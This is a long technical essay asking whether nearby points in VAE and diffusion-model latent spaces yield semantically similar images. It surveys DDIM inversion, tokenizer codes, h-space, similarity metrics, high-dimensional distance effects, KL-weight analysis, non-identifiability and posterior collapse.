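# Do nearby points in the latent spaces of VAEs and diffusion models give semantically similar outputs?

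## Latent spaces, nearness and semantic similarity

A latent space is the space of vectors (lists of numbers) that a generative model turns into outputs such as images, sentences or molecules. Many people assume that vectors close together in this space produce similar outputs. Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, treats as a "folk theory" the usual view that distances between vectors mirror the differences people perceive between images. This theory developed around two older families of image generator, variational autoencoders (VAEs) and generative adversarial networks (GANs, which train a generator against a second network trained to tell its outputs from real data). Diffusion models, which now dominate image generation, fit this theory much less well.

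The question is hard to answer partly because "latent space" can mean several different things in a diffusion model, and "nearby" and "similar" are also ambiguous. Most of the evidence concerns images, so images are the example here.

### How a vector becomes an image

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks, an encoder that compresses an input into a short vector and a decoder that expands the vector again. They are trained together to make the decoder's output match the encoder's input. If the vector has three numbers, each picture becomes a point in three-dimensional space. An autoencoder compresses well but is poor at generating new pictures, because the decoder is trained only on points that the encoder produced, and its output for points between them is unpredictable.

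A variational autoencoder (VAE) is meant to fill the gaps in the latent space. Its encoder maps each input to a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and a width along each coordinate, and the decoder has to reconstruct the input from a random sample of that distribution. The training loss also penalises distributions that differ from a fixed prior, usually a standard Gaussian, and the KL weight sets the strength of this penalty. To generate a new image, one samples a vector from the prior and decodes it.

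Diffusion models start from noise. During training, engineers take an image $x_0$ and mix it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ in growing proportions:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step number $t$ rises, so almost nothing of the image remains at the last step, $T$. A network called the denoiser learns to estimate the noise in $x_t$. To generate an image, the sampler draws pure noise $x_T$, called the initial noise, and works backward, removing a little of the estimated noise at each step until an image is left.

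Running diffusion on raw pixels takes a lot of computation, much of it on detail that nobody can see. Most systems therefore work in two stages, as the essay *Generative modelling in latent space* explains. Engineers first train an autoencoder, called the image tokenizer, and freeze it. They then train a diffusion model on the compressed codes instead of the pixels. To generate an image, the diffusion model turns noise into a code, and the tokenizer's decoder turns the code into a picture. According to *Generative Models* (2026), nearly all large image and video generators now work this way.

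The tokenizer is usually derived from a VAE, with the KL weight reduced by several orders of magnitude. According to the essay, the "V" has become meaningless. The "VAE" inside a modern image generator is thus quite different from a VAE in the original sense, whose prior one can sample directly, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

### One noise vector, one image

The original diffusion sampler adds a dash of fresh random noise at every step, so a single starting vector can lead to many images. Under that procedure it makes little sense to ask what a starting vector "means". Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, removed the fresh noise. Their sampler, DDIM, takes the network's noise estimate $\hat\epsilon$ at $x_t$, uses it to work out a guess at the finished image, and then mixes guess and estimate in the proportions that belong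 to the previous step:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}},\qquad x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat\epsilon$$

These two lines contain no randomness, so once the model, the prompt and the number of steps are fixed, each initial noise vector yields exactly one image. A sampler with this property is called deterministic, and most research on nearness in diffusion models depends on having one. Song and colleagues also found that the same initial noise gives images with similar high-level features whether the sampler runs for ten steps or a thousand, which suggests that the noise vector itself determines some of those features.

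The function can also be approximately inverted. DDIM inversion starts from a real image and applies the same formula in the direction of increasing noise, ending at a vector that should regenerate the image. An exact inverse would require the noise estimate at the next, noisier point, which is not yet available, so the method uses the estimate at the current point. Each step therefore introduces a small error that affects the result.

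### The spaces inside one generator

In the first generation of Stable Diffusion text-to-image models, the tokenizer compresses a 512×512 image from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, which is 48 times fewer. The compressed code is a 64×64 grid with 4 numbers at each position. The initial noise and every partly denoised state have the same shape, because the model turns the noise into such a code step by step.

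The denoiser in these models is a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input to a small grid and then enlarges it again. The activations at its narrowest point are called the bottleneck features, or h-space, a name that comes from Kwon, Jeong and Uh's *Diffusion Models Already Have A Semantic Latent Space*. In *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (2024), Schaerf gives their usual size as 1280×8×8, or 81,920 numbers, compared with about 512 for a typical GAN. The network produces a new set at every sampling step. Despite its name, the bottleneck is five times the size of the code that passes through the network.

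Some diffusion models are designed with an additional latent space. In *Diffusion Autoencoders*, Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder that summarises an image in 512 numbers. The denoiser starts from the usual initial noise and receives these numbers at every step.

| Space | Typical size | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer's code | 4×64×64 = 16,384 for a 512×512 image in Stable Diffusion v1 | The whole picture, apart from fine texture that the decoder fills in |
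| Initial noise | Same as the code | With a deterministic sampler and a fixed prompt, the whole picture; in text-to-image models chiefly its composition |
| Partly denoised states | Same as the code, one per sampling step | The final picture, by way of the steps that remain |
| Bottleneck features (h-space) | 512×8×8 or 1280×8×8, one set per sampling step | Most of the high-level content, but not the background |
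| Separate semantic code | 512 | Identity, face shape, lighting and overall structure, in models that have one |

The last column rests on experiments that change one input and hold the others fixed. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, swapped the bottleneck features of two generated faces while keeping each face's noise. High-level traits such as gender were swapped, but the backgrounds stayed the same. Bottleneck features therefore don't fully describe an image, because U-Nets also have skip connections that carry information around the bottleneck. Preechakul and colleagues kept the 512-number semantic code fixed and drew new initial noise, which changed only hair, skin and other small details. New semantic codes gave entirely different people. "Initial noise" can therefore refer to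 a vector that controls nearly everything in the image or, as in their model, very little.

Researchers also treat a diffusion model's partly denoised states as a latent space. *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) edits images by shifting the state $x_t$ in chosen directions at chosen steps.

Newer generators use much larger codes than Stable Diffusion v1. The tokenizers of Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and the first Qwen-Image use 16 numbers per position on a grid one-eighth the image's width and height, while that of Qwen-Image-2.0 uses 64 numbers per position on a grid one-sixteenth the width and height (Qwen, 2026). Both designs turn a 1024×1024 image into 262,144 numbers, a 12-fold reduction, compared with 48-fold for Stable Diffusion v1. FLUX.2 uses 32 numbers per position at one-eighth scale (*ImageTTS*, 2026), so it compresses only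 6-fold.

The other change is the move away from the U-Net. Qwen-Image-2.0 and FLUX.2 both use transformers as denoisers, and *SDiT* (2026) explains that diffusion transformers work without the U-Net's downsampling. They have no bottleneck to examine, so results about h-space describe an architecture that the newest systems no longer use, though many older models still do.

### Three questions in one

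"Nearby points give similar outputs" can mean at least three things, and a space can satisfy one of them and fail another.

Local continuity concerns how much a single output changes when its latent point moves a little. Let $G$ be the whole map from latent point to image. For a latent point $z$ and a step $\delta$, the stretch is the distance between $G(z+\delta)$ and $G(z)$ divided by the length of $\delta$. If stretch is low everywhere, no small step can produce a large change. Any network with finite weights and ordinary activations is continuous, so the useful question is how small a step must be for the output to stay recognisably the same.

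Neighbourhood structure concerns whether different outputs that lie close together in latent space are semantically similar. For example, one can encode a thousand photographs, find the ten nearest to a photograph of a dog, and count how many show dogs. The share of neighbours with the same class label is called neighbour purity. Global order is a stronger property, in which distance ranks similarity across the whole space. If point A is nearer to B than to C, then image A resembles B more than it resembles C, even when all three points are far apart.

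A latent space can group similar outputs together without having a meaningful global arrangement. For example, dogs, cats and lorries could form tight, separate clusters, with the lorries between the dogs and the cats. A decoder's output could also change smoothly along a line from a dog to a cat to another dog, but whether two points a moderate distance apart share content would depend on where they are on the line.

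Compression does not guarantee that nearby codes give similar outputs. *Generative modelling in latent space* gives the example of entropy coding, the last stage of JPEG compression, which assigns shorter codes to more common patterns. It loses no information, but a small change in the picture can scramble the coded sequence. Learned codes usually keep far more of the picture's structure. The first few principal components of Stable Diffusion codes, viewed as colours, look like noisy thumbnails in which animals from the original pictures are still recognisable.

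For that reason the essay calls such codes "advanced pixels". If the description is right, a small change to the tokenizer's code should change the image only a little, as a small change to pixel values does, so nearby codes should give images with similar colours and layout. But images with similar meaning may have codes that are far apart, since a photograph shifted sideways by a few dozen pixels keeps its content but ends up far from the original in pixel space.

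Schaerf's 2025 paper is more critical of the same space. It splits the folk theory into four assumptions: density (every point in the distribution decodes to something sensible), smoothness (small moves give small variations), organisation (distance mirrors perceived similarity) and relevance (moving in the space noticeably changes the output). Smoothness here means local continuity, while organisation covers both neighbourhoods and global order. Schaerf finds that the tokenizer's code is not dense, smooth or organised. The initial noise is dense but only partly smooth, because an image "quickly jumps to a completely different" one as its noise moves.

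These scores are based on a handful of example images, made by adding noise with the same distribution as the latent space itself. Noise that large moves a point a long way, so the images are evidence against density and organisation more than against local continuity. The conflict with the "advanced pixels" account may therefore be smaller than it looks. Both accounts can be right if nearby points in the tokenizer's latent space decode to similar images but longer distances have no semantic meaning.

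### Points that encode data and points that do not

Density matters because it determines which part of a latent space an experiment measures. Some latent points encode real images, because an encoder or an inversion procedure produced them from a photograph. Others were not produced from any image.

The points that encode real images occupy a tiny, irregularly shaped part of a tokenizer's latent space. Drawing each of a code's 16,384 numbers independently from a Gaussian and decoding the result does not produce a sensible picture, which is why a diffusion model has to be trained to produce codes. Classical VAEs come closer to filling their latent space, but according to the essay, even their encoded data, taken together, rarely match the Gaussian prior. Adding small perturbations to encoded photographs therefore tests a different region from sampling at random, and the decoder has been trained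 only on the region around encoded images.

Any draw of Gaussian noise is a valid starting point for a diffusion model, but the vectors that DDIM inversion recovers from images differ from true noise. *There and Back Again* (Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja, 2024) compared the two by averaging the 20 strongest correlations between values in 8×8 patches. For SDXL, a text-to-image model, the average was 0.036 for true noise, 0.155 for inverted vectors and 0.637 for finished image codes. Inverted vectors thus keep a faint trace of the image, and in some models the object's outline is visible in them.

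The inverted vectors also vary too little. In DiT, a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet (a large set of labelled photographs), their values had a standard deviation of 0.43 where the image was smooth, such as a clear sky, and 0.54 elsewhere, compared with 1 for true noise. Staniszewski and colleagues traced much of the problem to the first inversion steps, and got vectors closer to true noise by replacing those steps with ordinary added noise.

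This matters whenever a study inverts photographs and measures distances between the resulting latents. Two inverted skies may lie close together because inversion flattened both, so we can't infer anything from their closeness about two vectors sampled at random for generation.

### What counts as similar

Comparing the images generated from two latent points requires a measure of similarity. The easiest to compute is pixel distance, the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. This measure is exact but crude, and *Beyond Spatio-Temporal Priors* (2026) notes that slight misalignments can increase it sharply without affecting human perception.

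*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) introduced LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. It passes both images through a network pretrained on image classification, compares the normalised activations at several layers, weights the differences and averages them over the image. The weights were learned from the choices of people who saw a reference image and two distorted versions of it and picked the version closer to the reference. LPIPS compares images at a level between raw colour and content.

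To compare content, researchers usually use CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, or DINO, which learns from images without labels. Each turns an image into a feature vector, and the similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Image-editing researchers use these scores to measure how much of the original an edit preserves; *What We Talk About When We Talk About Emotion Editing* (2026) reports both, along with LPIPS. *DiffSim* (2024) criticizes them for emphasizing category over fine-grained appearance, though that bias is partly useful for judging semantic similarity.

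Measuring similarity by class label ignores all differences within a class. Two images score 1 if a classifier or a dataset gives them the same label and 0 otherwise, so every image labelled "dog" is equally similar to every other.

In an example adapted from *Generative modelling in latent space*, a tokenizer encodes and decodes a photograph of a dog in a field, and the decoder replaces the grass with other grass. The original and the reconstruction often look identical side by side, but flipping between them in place shows differences almost everywhere in the lower half. The pixel distance is large. The LPIPS distance should be modest, since tokenizers are usually trained with a loss of that kind, and the two images should be close together in CLIP and DINO embeddings. Both have the class label "dog", and whether a person calls them the same picture depends on how they are presented.

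If an error of the same size appears in the dog's eyes instead of the grass, the pixel distance and the label "dog" stay the same, but a person notices at once. A study that reports "similar outputs" using one of these measures has shown similarity only by that measure.

Human judgement is the natural standard for similarity, but people also judge similarity in more than one way. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) collected about a million judgements on some 24,000 triplets of generated images, asking people to pick the odd one out by a named aspect such as colour, pose, lighting or background. Two randomly chosen people agreed 67.5% of the time, where guessing would give 33.3%. LPIPS matched a random person's choice 46.2% of the time, and DreamSim, a newer metric trained on human judgements of synthetic images, 50.5%. The best general-purpose vision-language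 model reached 58.4%, and a model that the team tuned on its own data came within 2.8 points of the human figure.

The comparison puts LPIPS and DreamSim at a disadvantage because they give one score per pair and cannot take the named aspect into account. Wang and colleagues also made the triplets difficult by using images that differ in several respects at once. Still, moving a latent point a moderate distance changes the output in roughly this way. For example, a dog may still be a dog but have a different pose and a different sky behind it. Whether the output is "similar" then depends on which aspect is being compared. *CLPIPS* (2026) reports much the same problem when people try to recreate an image by adjusting a prompt, with standard metrics agreeing only moderately with human rankings.

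### Distances in 16,384 dimensions

Nearness in noise space is counterintuitive. The initial noise of Stable Diffusion v1, for example, is a vector of 4×64×64 = 16,384 independent numbers drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.

The squared length of the vector is the sum of 16,384 squares that each average 1, so it averages 16,384 and the length is about $\sqrt{16{,}384}=128$. The sum varies by about 181 from draw to draw, which changes the length by only 0.7. Practically every noise vector therefore lies on a thin shell of radius 128, and almost none lies near the centre, even though the Gaussian density is highest there.

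The difference between two random noise vectors has variance 2 in each of its 16,384 coordinates, so the squared distance between them averages 32,768 and the distance is about 181. This is $128\sqrt{2}$ because each vector has length about 128 and the two are almost at right angles, typically to within half a degree. The distance has a standard deviation of about 1, so random pairs are all about equally far apart, with 99.7% of them between 178 and 184.

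Distances between random points vary much more in low-dimensional spaces. With a two-number latent vector, which many textbook VAEs use because it is easy to plot, the average distance is about 1.8 and the typical variation is 0.9, so some pairs nearly coincide and others are far apart. With 512 independent Gaussian numbers, the average is 32 and the typical variation is 1, or 3% of the average. The variation falls to about half a percent at 16,384 numbers and about an eighth of a percent at the 262,144 numbers of Qwen-Image-2.0.

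This effect matters for all three questions. Among a million random noise vectors, the nearest to a given vector will be about 176 away, 3% closer than a typical one. Counting shared labels among such "neighbours" is almost useless for studying nearness, because none of them is near. Random draws are no better for testing global order, since a ranking by distance would depend on differences of a unit or two in 181. Any study that needs close pairs in noise space has to make them by perturbing a vector.

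Local continuity still holds, but the size of a step should be judged against the distance between independent noise vectors. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every coordinate moves the vector about 12.8 units, or 7% of that distance. Moving halfway to another noise vector in a straight line ends only about 91 units from the origin, far inside the shell where noise vectors concentrate, and the sampler almost never starts there. Interpolation experiments usually follow an arc for this reason.

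These figures do not hold for codes of real images, because their numbers are far from independent. In a picture of the sky, for example, neighbouring positions hold nearly the same values. Distances between encoded images can therefore vary a good deal, so a nearest-neighbour search in the tokenizer's space can find images that are much closer to the query than most others are.

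## What VAE training does and does not require of neighbouring points

The VAE loss function encourages neighbouring points to decode to similar outputs only within the range of the noise that the encoder adds around each input during training, and that range can be tiny. This noise is the usual reason people expect neighbouring points to decode alike.

### The loss, term by term

For an input $x$, let $\mu_j$ and $s_j$ be the mean and width of its cloud, the Gaussian that the encoder outputs, along latent coordinate $j$. With $z$ drawn at random from the cloud and $g$ as the decoder, training reduces

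$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_z\|x-g(z)\|^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_j\left(\mu_j^2+s_j^2-\log s_j^2-1\right)$$

The first part of the VAE loss is the reconstruction error, averaged over the cloud of latent points that the encoder assigns to an input. The output noise $\sigma$ sets how strongly a given error is penalised. The second part is the KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$, which equals 1 in the original VAE.

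Because the error is an average over the whole cloud, the decoder has to return something like $x$ from most points in it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models*, worked this out for small clouds. If every coordinate has the same width $s$, the expected squared error is approximately

$$\|x-g(\mu)\|^2+s^2\,T(\mu)$$

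where $T(\mu)$ is the sum of the decoder's squared slopes at the cloud's centre. Training can lower the second term by making the decoder flatter or by making the cloud narrower. If reconstruction were the only goal, the widths would shrink to zero and leave an ordinary autoencoder.

The KL penalty keeps the clouds from shrinking to points, because its $s_j^2-\log s_j^2$ part is smallest at $s_j=1$ and grows without limit as the width $s_j$ approaches zero. Its $\mu_j^2$ part pulls the centres towards the origin, so the clouds cannot avoid overlapping by moving apart indefinitely.

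Chadebec and Allassonnière (2022), in *A Geometric Perspective on Variational Autoencoders*, describe the result geometrically, measuring distance from each cloud's centre in units of the cloud's width in the direction of travel. Points close to the centre by this measure decode to outputs close to $x$ in squared pixel distance. The unit differs from cloud to cloud, so a step of 0.05 may be trivial near one image and very large near another.

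### How wide the clouds are

A one-dimensional case gives the width exactly. Suppose there is a single latent coordinate and the decoder is a straight line with slope $a$. The parts of the loss that depend on the width are

$$\frac{a^2s^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{\beta}{2}\left(s^2-\log s^2\right)$$

and setting the derivative with respect to $s^2$ to zero gives the best variance:

$$s^2=\frac{\beta}{\beta+a^2/\sigma^2}$$

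In *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, Kumar and Poole (2020) derived the general version, which replaces $a^2$ with a matrix built from the decoder's slopes.

Now let $a^2/\sigma^2=100$, so that moving one unit in latent space changes the output by ten times the output noise.

| KL weight β | Best cloud width $s$ | Output change over one width | Extra loss if the decoder were ten times steeper |
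|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1σ | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1σ | 0.023 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.001σ | 0.0000023 |

The decoder has to give similar outputs within about 0.1 of each centre at β = 1, and within about 0.0001 at β = 0.000001. In every row, the output changes by about $\sigma\sqrt\beta$ over one cloud width. This would hold for almost any other slope, because a steeper decoder gets a narrower cloud. The loss therefore sets no fixed limit on stretch.

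It does discourage steepness a little. Putting the best width back into the loss leaves a cost of

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\log\left(1+\frac{a^2}{\beta\sigma^2}\right)$$

which grows only with the logarithm of the slope. The last column of the table comes from this formula. At β = 1, a tenfold steeper decoder costs 2.3 units of loss, which training will pay if the extra slope buys enough accuracy. At β = 0.000001 the cost is close to nothing.

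Kumar and Poole tested how much of a VAE's behaviour this hidden penalty explains by replacing the random noise with an explicit penalty on the decoder's slope. On photographs of faces, the two kinds of model had similar FID scores across a range of KL weights. Encoder noise thus works much like a mild smoothness penalty on the decoder. That penalty applies at the encoded points, so it does not affect regions of latent space far from any encoded input.

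The noise can also influence which inputs end up next to each other, but only where clouds overlap. The decoder can give only one output at a point that two clouds share, and under a squared-error loss the best output is a weighted average of the two inputs. If both inputs are equally likely to have produced that point, the average misses each of them by half the distance between them. This error is smaller when the inputs look alike, so when clouds are crowded enough to overlap, training favours placing similar inputs next to each other.

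Crowding in a latent space depends heavily on its dimension. In a two-dimensional space, a disc of radius 2 holds 86% of the prior and has the same area as only 400 discs of radius 0.1. The clouds of sixty thousand training images have to overlap there, and the loss favours overlap between similar images. In a space of 16,384 dimensions, a cloud of width 0.1 reaches only about 7% of the way from one random point to another. Clouds of unrelated images stay far apart, so the overlap argument barely applies. The two-dimensional maps of handwritten digits in textbooks are therefore a poor guide to large latent spaces.

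### The KL weight in image tokenizers

The autoencoders in image generators use weights close to the one in the bottom row of the table. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion, uses a weight of about $10^{-6}$ to keep reconstructions sharp. According to *Distribution Matching Variational AutoEncoder* (2025), large weights frequently cause collapse, so tokenizers use very small ones.

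The comparison with the worked example is only rough, because tokenizer losses have a different scale. The tokenizer in *Diffusable Latents from Structure-Agnostic Distillation* (2026) combines absolute pixel error with LPIPS, learns the output variance during training, and later adds an adversarial loss. *Embrace the Gap* (2022) points out that the effects of output noise and KL weight on the decoder cannot be separated. In the formula for the best variance, only the product $\beta\sigma^2$ matters, so a β of $10^{-6}$ has no definite meaning without a value for σ. Summing the error over the pixel values of a 512×512 colour image, instead of averaging it, changes the effective KL weight by a factor of 786,432.

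The scale of the codes is also arbitrary. *Exploring Representation-Aligned Latent Space for Better Generation* (2025) gives a range of about −66 to 68 for the codes of Stable Diffusion's tokenizer, far wider than a standard Gaussian would produce. A width of 0.01 is a much smaller fraction of that range than of a range from −3 to 3.

Li, Zhou and colleagues describe the variance of the encoder's distributions as negligible at these KL weights, so it hardly matters whether the diffusion model trains on their means or on random samples from them. In a two-dimensional toy version, they found that the codes collapsed into a thin, needle-like shape and that the decoder produced nothing meaningful just outside it. If neighbouring codes in a real tokenizer do decode to similar pictures, this is probably due more to the decoder's architecture and its other losses than to the KL term.

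A small latent distance does not by itself guarantee similar outputs. *SpeeDiff* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) trained a tokenizer and a diffusion model together, so the encoder could lower the diffusion loss by changing the codes. The encoder squeezed the codes into a few narrow peaks. The diffusion model then estimated the clean codes with nearly zero latent error, but the decoded pictures were still substantially wrong. Adding a penalty on the decoded estimate prevented the squeeze and cut FID from 33.95 to 5.79.

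### Why a text autoencoder can put any sentence anywhere

Reconstruction alone may put no constraint on which inputs are neighbours in the latent space. *Educating Text Autoencoders* (Shen, Mueller and colleagues, 2020) shows this for sequences of discrete symbols, with both an experiment and a proof.

Their artificial data had five clusters. They drew a random sequence of 50 zeros and ones as the centre of each cluster, then made 100 sequences from each centre by flipping each element with probability 0.2. Two sequences from the same cluster differ in about 16 places on average, and two from different clusters in about 25. The latent space had two dimensions, so they could plot it directly.

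The model was an adversarial autoencoder. Its encoder maps each sequence to a single point rather than a cloud, and a second network, the discriminator, pushes the points as a group to look like draws from a Gaussian prior. The model did everything its loss required, since it reconstructed every sequence perfectly and the discriminator could not distinguish its points from draws from the prior. But the plot showed the five clusters mixed together.

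Shen and colleagues then flipped elements of each input at random and trained the model to recover the original, leaving everything else the same. This denoising version also reconstructed perfectly, and it kept the five clusters apart. They got similar results with flip rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and with five latent dimensions.

The proof rests on three assumptions:

- The encoder can learn any mapping from sequences to points.
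- The decoder can approximate any distribution over sequences, provided that the log-probability of each sequence changes by at most $L$ per unit of latent distance. This is a cap on stretch.
- The discriminator works so well that the codes amount to a fixed set of random draws from the prior.

Under these assumptions, the only choice left is which sequence goes with which point. Theorem 1 shows that, for plain reconstruction, every one-to-one pairing achieves the same best score. If we shuffle the sequences among the points, we can take the best decoder for the original pairing and shuffle its output labels in the same way, so that it assigns every sequence the same probability as before. The cap on stretch still holds because it restricts how probabilities change from point to point, not which sequences they belong to.

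The same relabelling works for a VAE on discrete data. If two sentences swap clouds and the decoder swaps its outputs to match, neither the reconstruction term nor the total KL penalty changes. Overlap between clouds doesn't favour placing similar sentences together either. Where the clouds of two sentences coincide, a decoder that gives each sentence a probability of one half has a reconstruction loss of $\log 2$, whether the sentences differ in one word or in all of them.

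Images behave differently from text because a decoder that outputs pixel values passes through intermediate values between one image and another. For example, four images of brightness 0, 1, 9 and 10 might be paired with latent points at 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1. Pairing them in order needs a decoder slope of 10 throughout. Swapping the middle two images needs a slope of 90 at both ends, so a decoder with its slope capped at 10 cannot learn that pairing, and a VAE's slope penalty discourages it. Four sentences have no such order to violate. Shen and colleagues note that it would be unreasonable to require smoothness in the text itself, since changing one word can make a grammatical sentence ungrammatical and drastically change its probability.

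The protection for images is limited, however, because the slope penalty is tiny at the weights used for image tokenizers and favours images that are close in pixels, which may not be close in meaning. *Diffusing in the Right Space* (Zhong, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared families of image tokenizers with nearly equal reconstruction quality and found that neighbour purity still varied within a family.

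Theorem 2 shows that with denoising, different arrangements of the latent space no longer score equally. It considers four sequences and four latent points, both grouped into two close pairs. The corruption turns each sequence into the other member of its pair half the time. If paired sequences sit next to each other in latent space, the decoder has two candidates for the original. If sequences from different pairs sit next to each other, the limit $L$ on the decoder's slope stops it from distinguishing them sharply, so it must spread its probability over all four. The matched arrangement therefore scores strictly better, provided the close latent points are less than about $0.69/L$ apart and the far ones are well separated. Without a limit on its slope, the decoder could separate any two points, and neither arrangement would score better.

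Theorem 3 extends the result to many sequences in equal clusters of size $K$, with corruption that moves a sequence only within its own cluster. The best achievable score is at most

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j:\,S_i\neq S_j}\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\big(L\,\|E(x_i)-E(x_j)\|\big)-\log K$$

where $E(x_i)$ is the code of sequence $i$ and $S_i$ its cluster. The bound rises as codes from different clusters move apart. It contains no information about which clusters resemble each other, so a space that meets it could still put restaurant complaints beside weather reports and far from restaurant praise. In the terms of the previous section, denoising supports neighbourhood structure, and global order remains open.

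These results concern the best possible score, but real training starts from a particular network. Shen and colleagues found that even an untrained recurrent encoder keeps many similar sentences close together, so a plain autoencoder may inherit some order that its loss does not require. On real restaurant reviews, the denoising model still kept about 1.5 to 2 times as many neighbours as the plain adversarial model.

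### Warped spaces with identical outputs

Relabelling is only possible for discrete data, but a continuous latent space can also change shape, most simply by rotation. A standard Gaussian prior is the same in every direction, so one can rotate the latent space, add the reverse rotation to the front of the decoder, and get exactly the same distribution of outputs. Statisticians call a model non-identifiable when different settings of its parameters produce the same distribution of data, because no amount of data could show which setting is right.

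Unlike a rotation, a twist can change the distances between points. In two dimensions, it rotates each point around the origin by an angle that depends on the point's distance from the origin. Each circle around the origin just rotates, so the Gaussian prior is unchanged. Two points on the same ray from the origin, at radii 1 and 1.5, are 0.5 apart. If the twist turns the outer circle half a turn further than the inner one, they end up on opposite sides of the origin, 2.5 apart. A decoder that first undoes the twist generates the same images with the same frequencies as the original decoder.

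This freedom disrupts neighbourhoods less than the shuffling of sentences does. The twist is smooth, so points that are close enough together stay close, though "close enough" may now mean a much smaller distance. The ranking of moderate and large distances, however, can change completely.

The encoder restricts this freedom somewhat. Kumar and Poole note that most VAEs allow only clouds whose axes line up with the latent coordinates. Rotating the space would tilt the clouds so that the encoder could no longer represent them, and the loss would rise, unless the clouds were equally wide in every direction and so looked the same after rotation. In a small experiment with two latent dimensions and two factors of different strength, they found that runs with better loss values settled on the same orientation, apart from flips and swaps of the axes. The restriction comes from the KL penalty, so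 it weakens as β shrinks. At the β values used for tokenizers, the loss differs only minutely between orientations.

Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, worked out what this means for distances. They treat the decoder's possible outputs as a curved surface in the space of all images, and the latent vector as coordinates on that surface. Two models with the same output distribution then give two sets of coordinates for the same surface. The proofs assume a bounded latent space and smooth decoders that cover the same surface. Each decoder must also map distinct latent points to distinct outputs, and its output must change at a nonzero rate in every latent direction. Ordinary VAE decoders need not give distinct points distinct outputs.

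Their Proposition 4.8 is that Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors, can be identifiable only if the learned surface is flat, meaning that it has zero curvature. A tube counts as flat because a sheet of paper can be rolled into one without changing any distance along the paper. A globe is not flat in this sense, so no flat map of the Earth keeps all distances in proportion, and different projections distort them in different ways. If the surface of plausible faces is curved like a globe, straight-line distances in a latent space can't match distances along the surface everywhere, and the data don't determine which distortion training will produce.

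Syrota and colleagues give an example with gene-activity data in which two models trained from scratch found similar clusters but placed them differently relative to each other. They prove that the geodesic distance, which follows the surface, does not have this problem.

A nearest-neighbour list from a single VAE may reflect the training run as well as the data. Very close neighbours are more reliable than moderately close ones, and rankings of distant points by Euclidean distance are the least reliable.

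### When the latent point stops mattering

A VAE can meet the requirement of similar outputs from nearby points by giving similar outputs everywhere, which is useless. In this case, called posterior collapse, the encoder returns the prior for every input, and the decoder's output no longer depends on the latent point.

The one-dimensional example shows when this happens. With slope $a=0$, the best encoder variance is exactly 1, the variance of the prior. If the data have variance $v$ and training also chooses the slope, the best slope satisfies $a^2=v-\beta\sigma^2$, or $a=0$ when $v$ is smaller than $\beta\sigma^2$. Training therefore does not encode any feature of the data with variance below $\beta\sigma^2$, and that feature's coordinate collapses. Raising the KL weight $\beta$ widens the clouds but also erases more of the low-variance features.

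VAEs with flexible decoders collapse more readily, because the decoder can model the data without using the latent code. *λ-VAE* (2026) reports that 378 of 512 latent dimensions collapsed in a VAE with a PixelCNN decoder, which predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. The standard loss differed little between the collapsed model (3.518 bits per dimension) and a repaired one (3.494). Text decoders that predict each word from the words before it have the same weakness. In Shen and colleagues' experiments on reviews, a standard VAE with β = 1 collapsed completely and could reconstruct almost nothing.

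*Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023) proves that collapse occurs if and only if the latent variables are non-identifiable, here meaning that different latent values explain the data equally well. Better optimisation therefore cannot always prevent it. Any test of smoothness should check for collapse first, since a fully collapsed VAE would get a perfect score.

### Latent holes

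Researchers use the term "latent hole" for two different defects. One is a region that is likely under the prior but that no training input's cloud reaches, so training never required the decoder to produce sensible output there. The other is a discontinuity, where a tiny step changes the output abruptly.

Unreached regions arise because the KL penalty acts on each cloud separately, while generation depends on all the clouds together. Their average over the dataset, called the aggregate posterior, should match the prior, but nothing guarantees that it does. *D2C* (2021) shows that its divergence from the prior can be small even when much of the prior is empty. If the prior is divided into many regions of equal probability and the encoded data fill every second one, nearly half the prior is empty, yet the divergence is only about $\log 2$, or 0.69. D2C cites a KL term of around 2,810 for NVAE,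 a large image VAE, so a difference of 0.69 would be too small to notice.

Longer training may not fix the mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the prior. *Characterizing and Avoiding Problematic Global Optima of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) shows that both this mismatch and posterior collapse can occur at the global optimum of the VAE loss. A higher KL weight does reduce the mismatch. In *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs* (2025), the aggregate posterior roughly matched the prior at very high weights, but at low weights the mismatch was large enough that a learned prior significantly improved the samples.

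At least for text, reducing collapse tends to create unreached regions. *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization* (2022) found no such regions in standard VAEs trained on text, but they appeared once researchers applied the usual remedies for collapse. This makes sense, because a collapsed encoder returns the prior for every sentence and so covers the whole prior.

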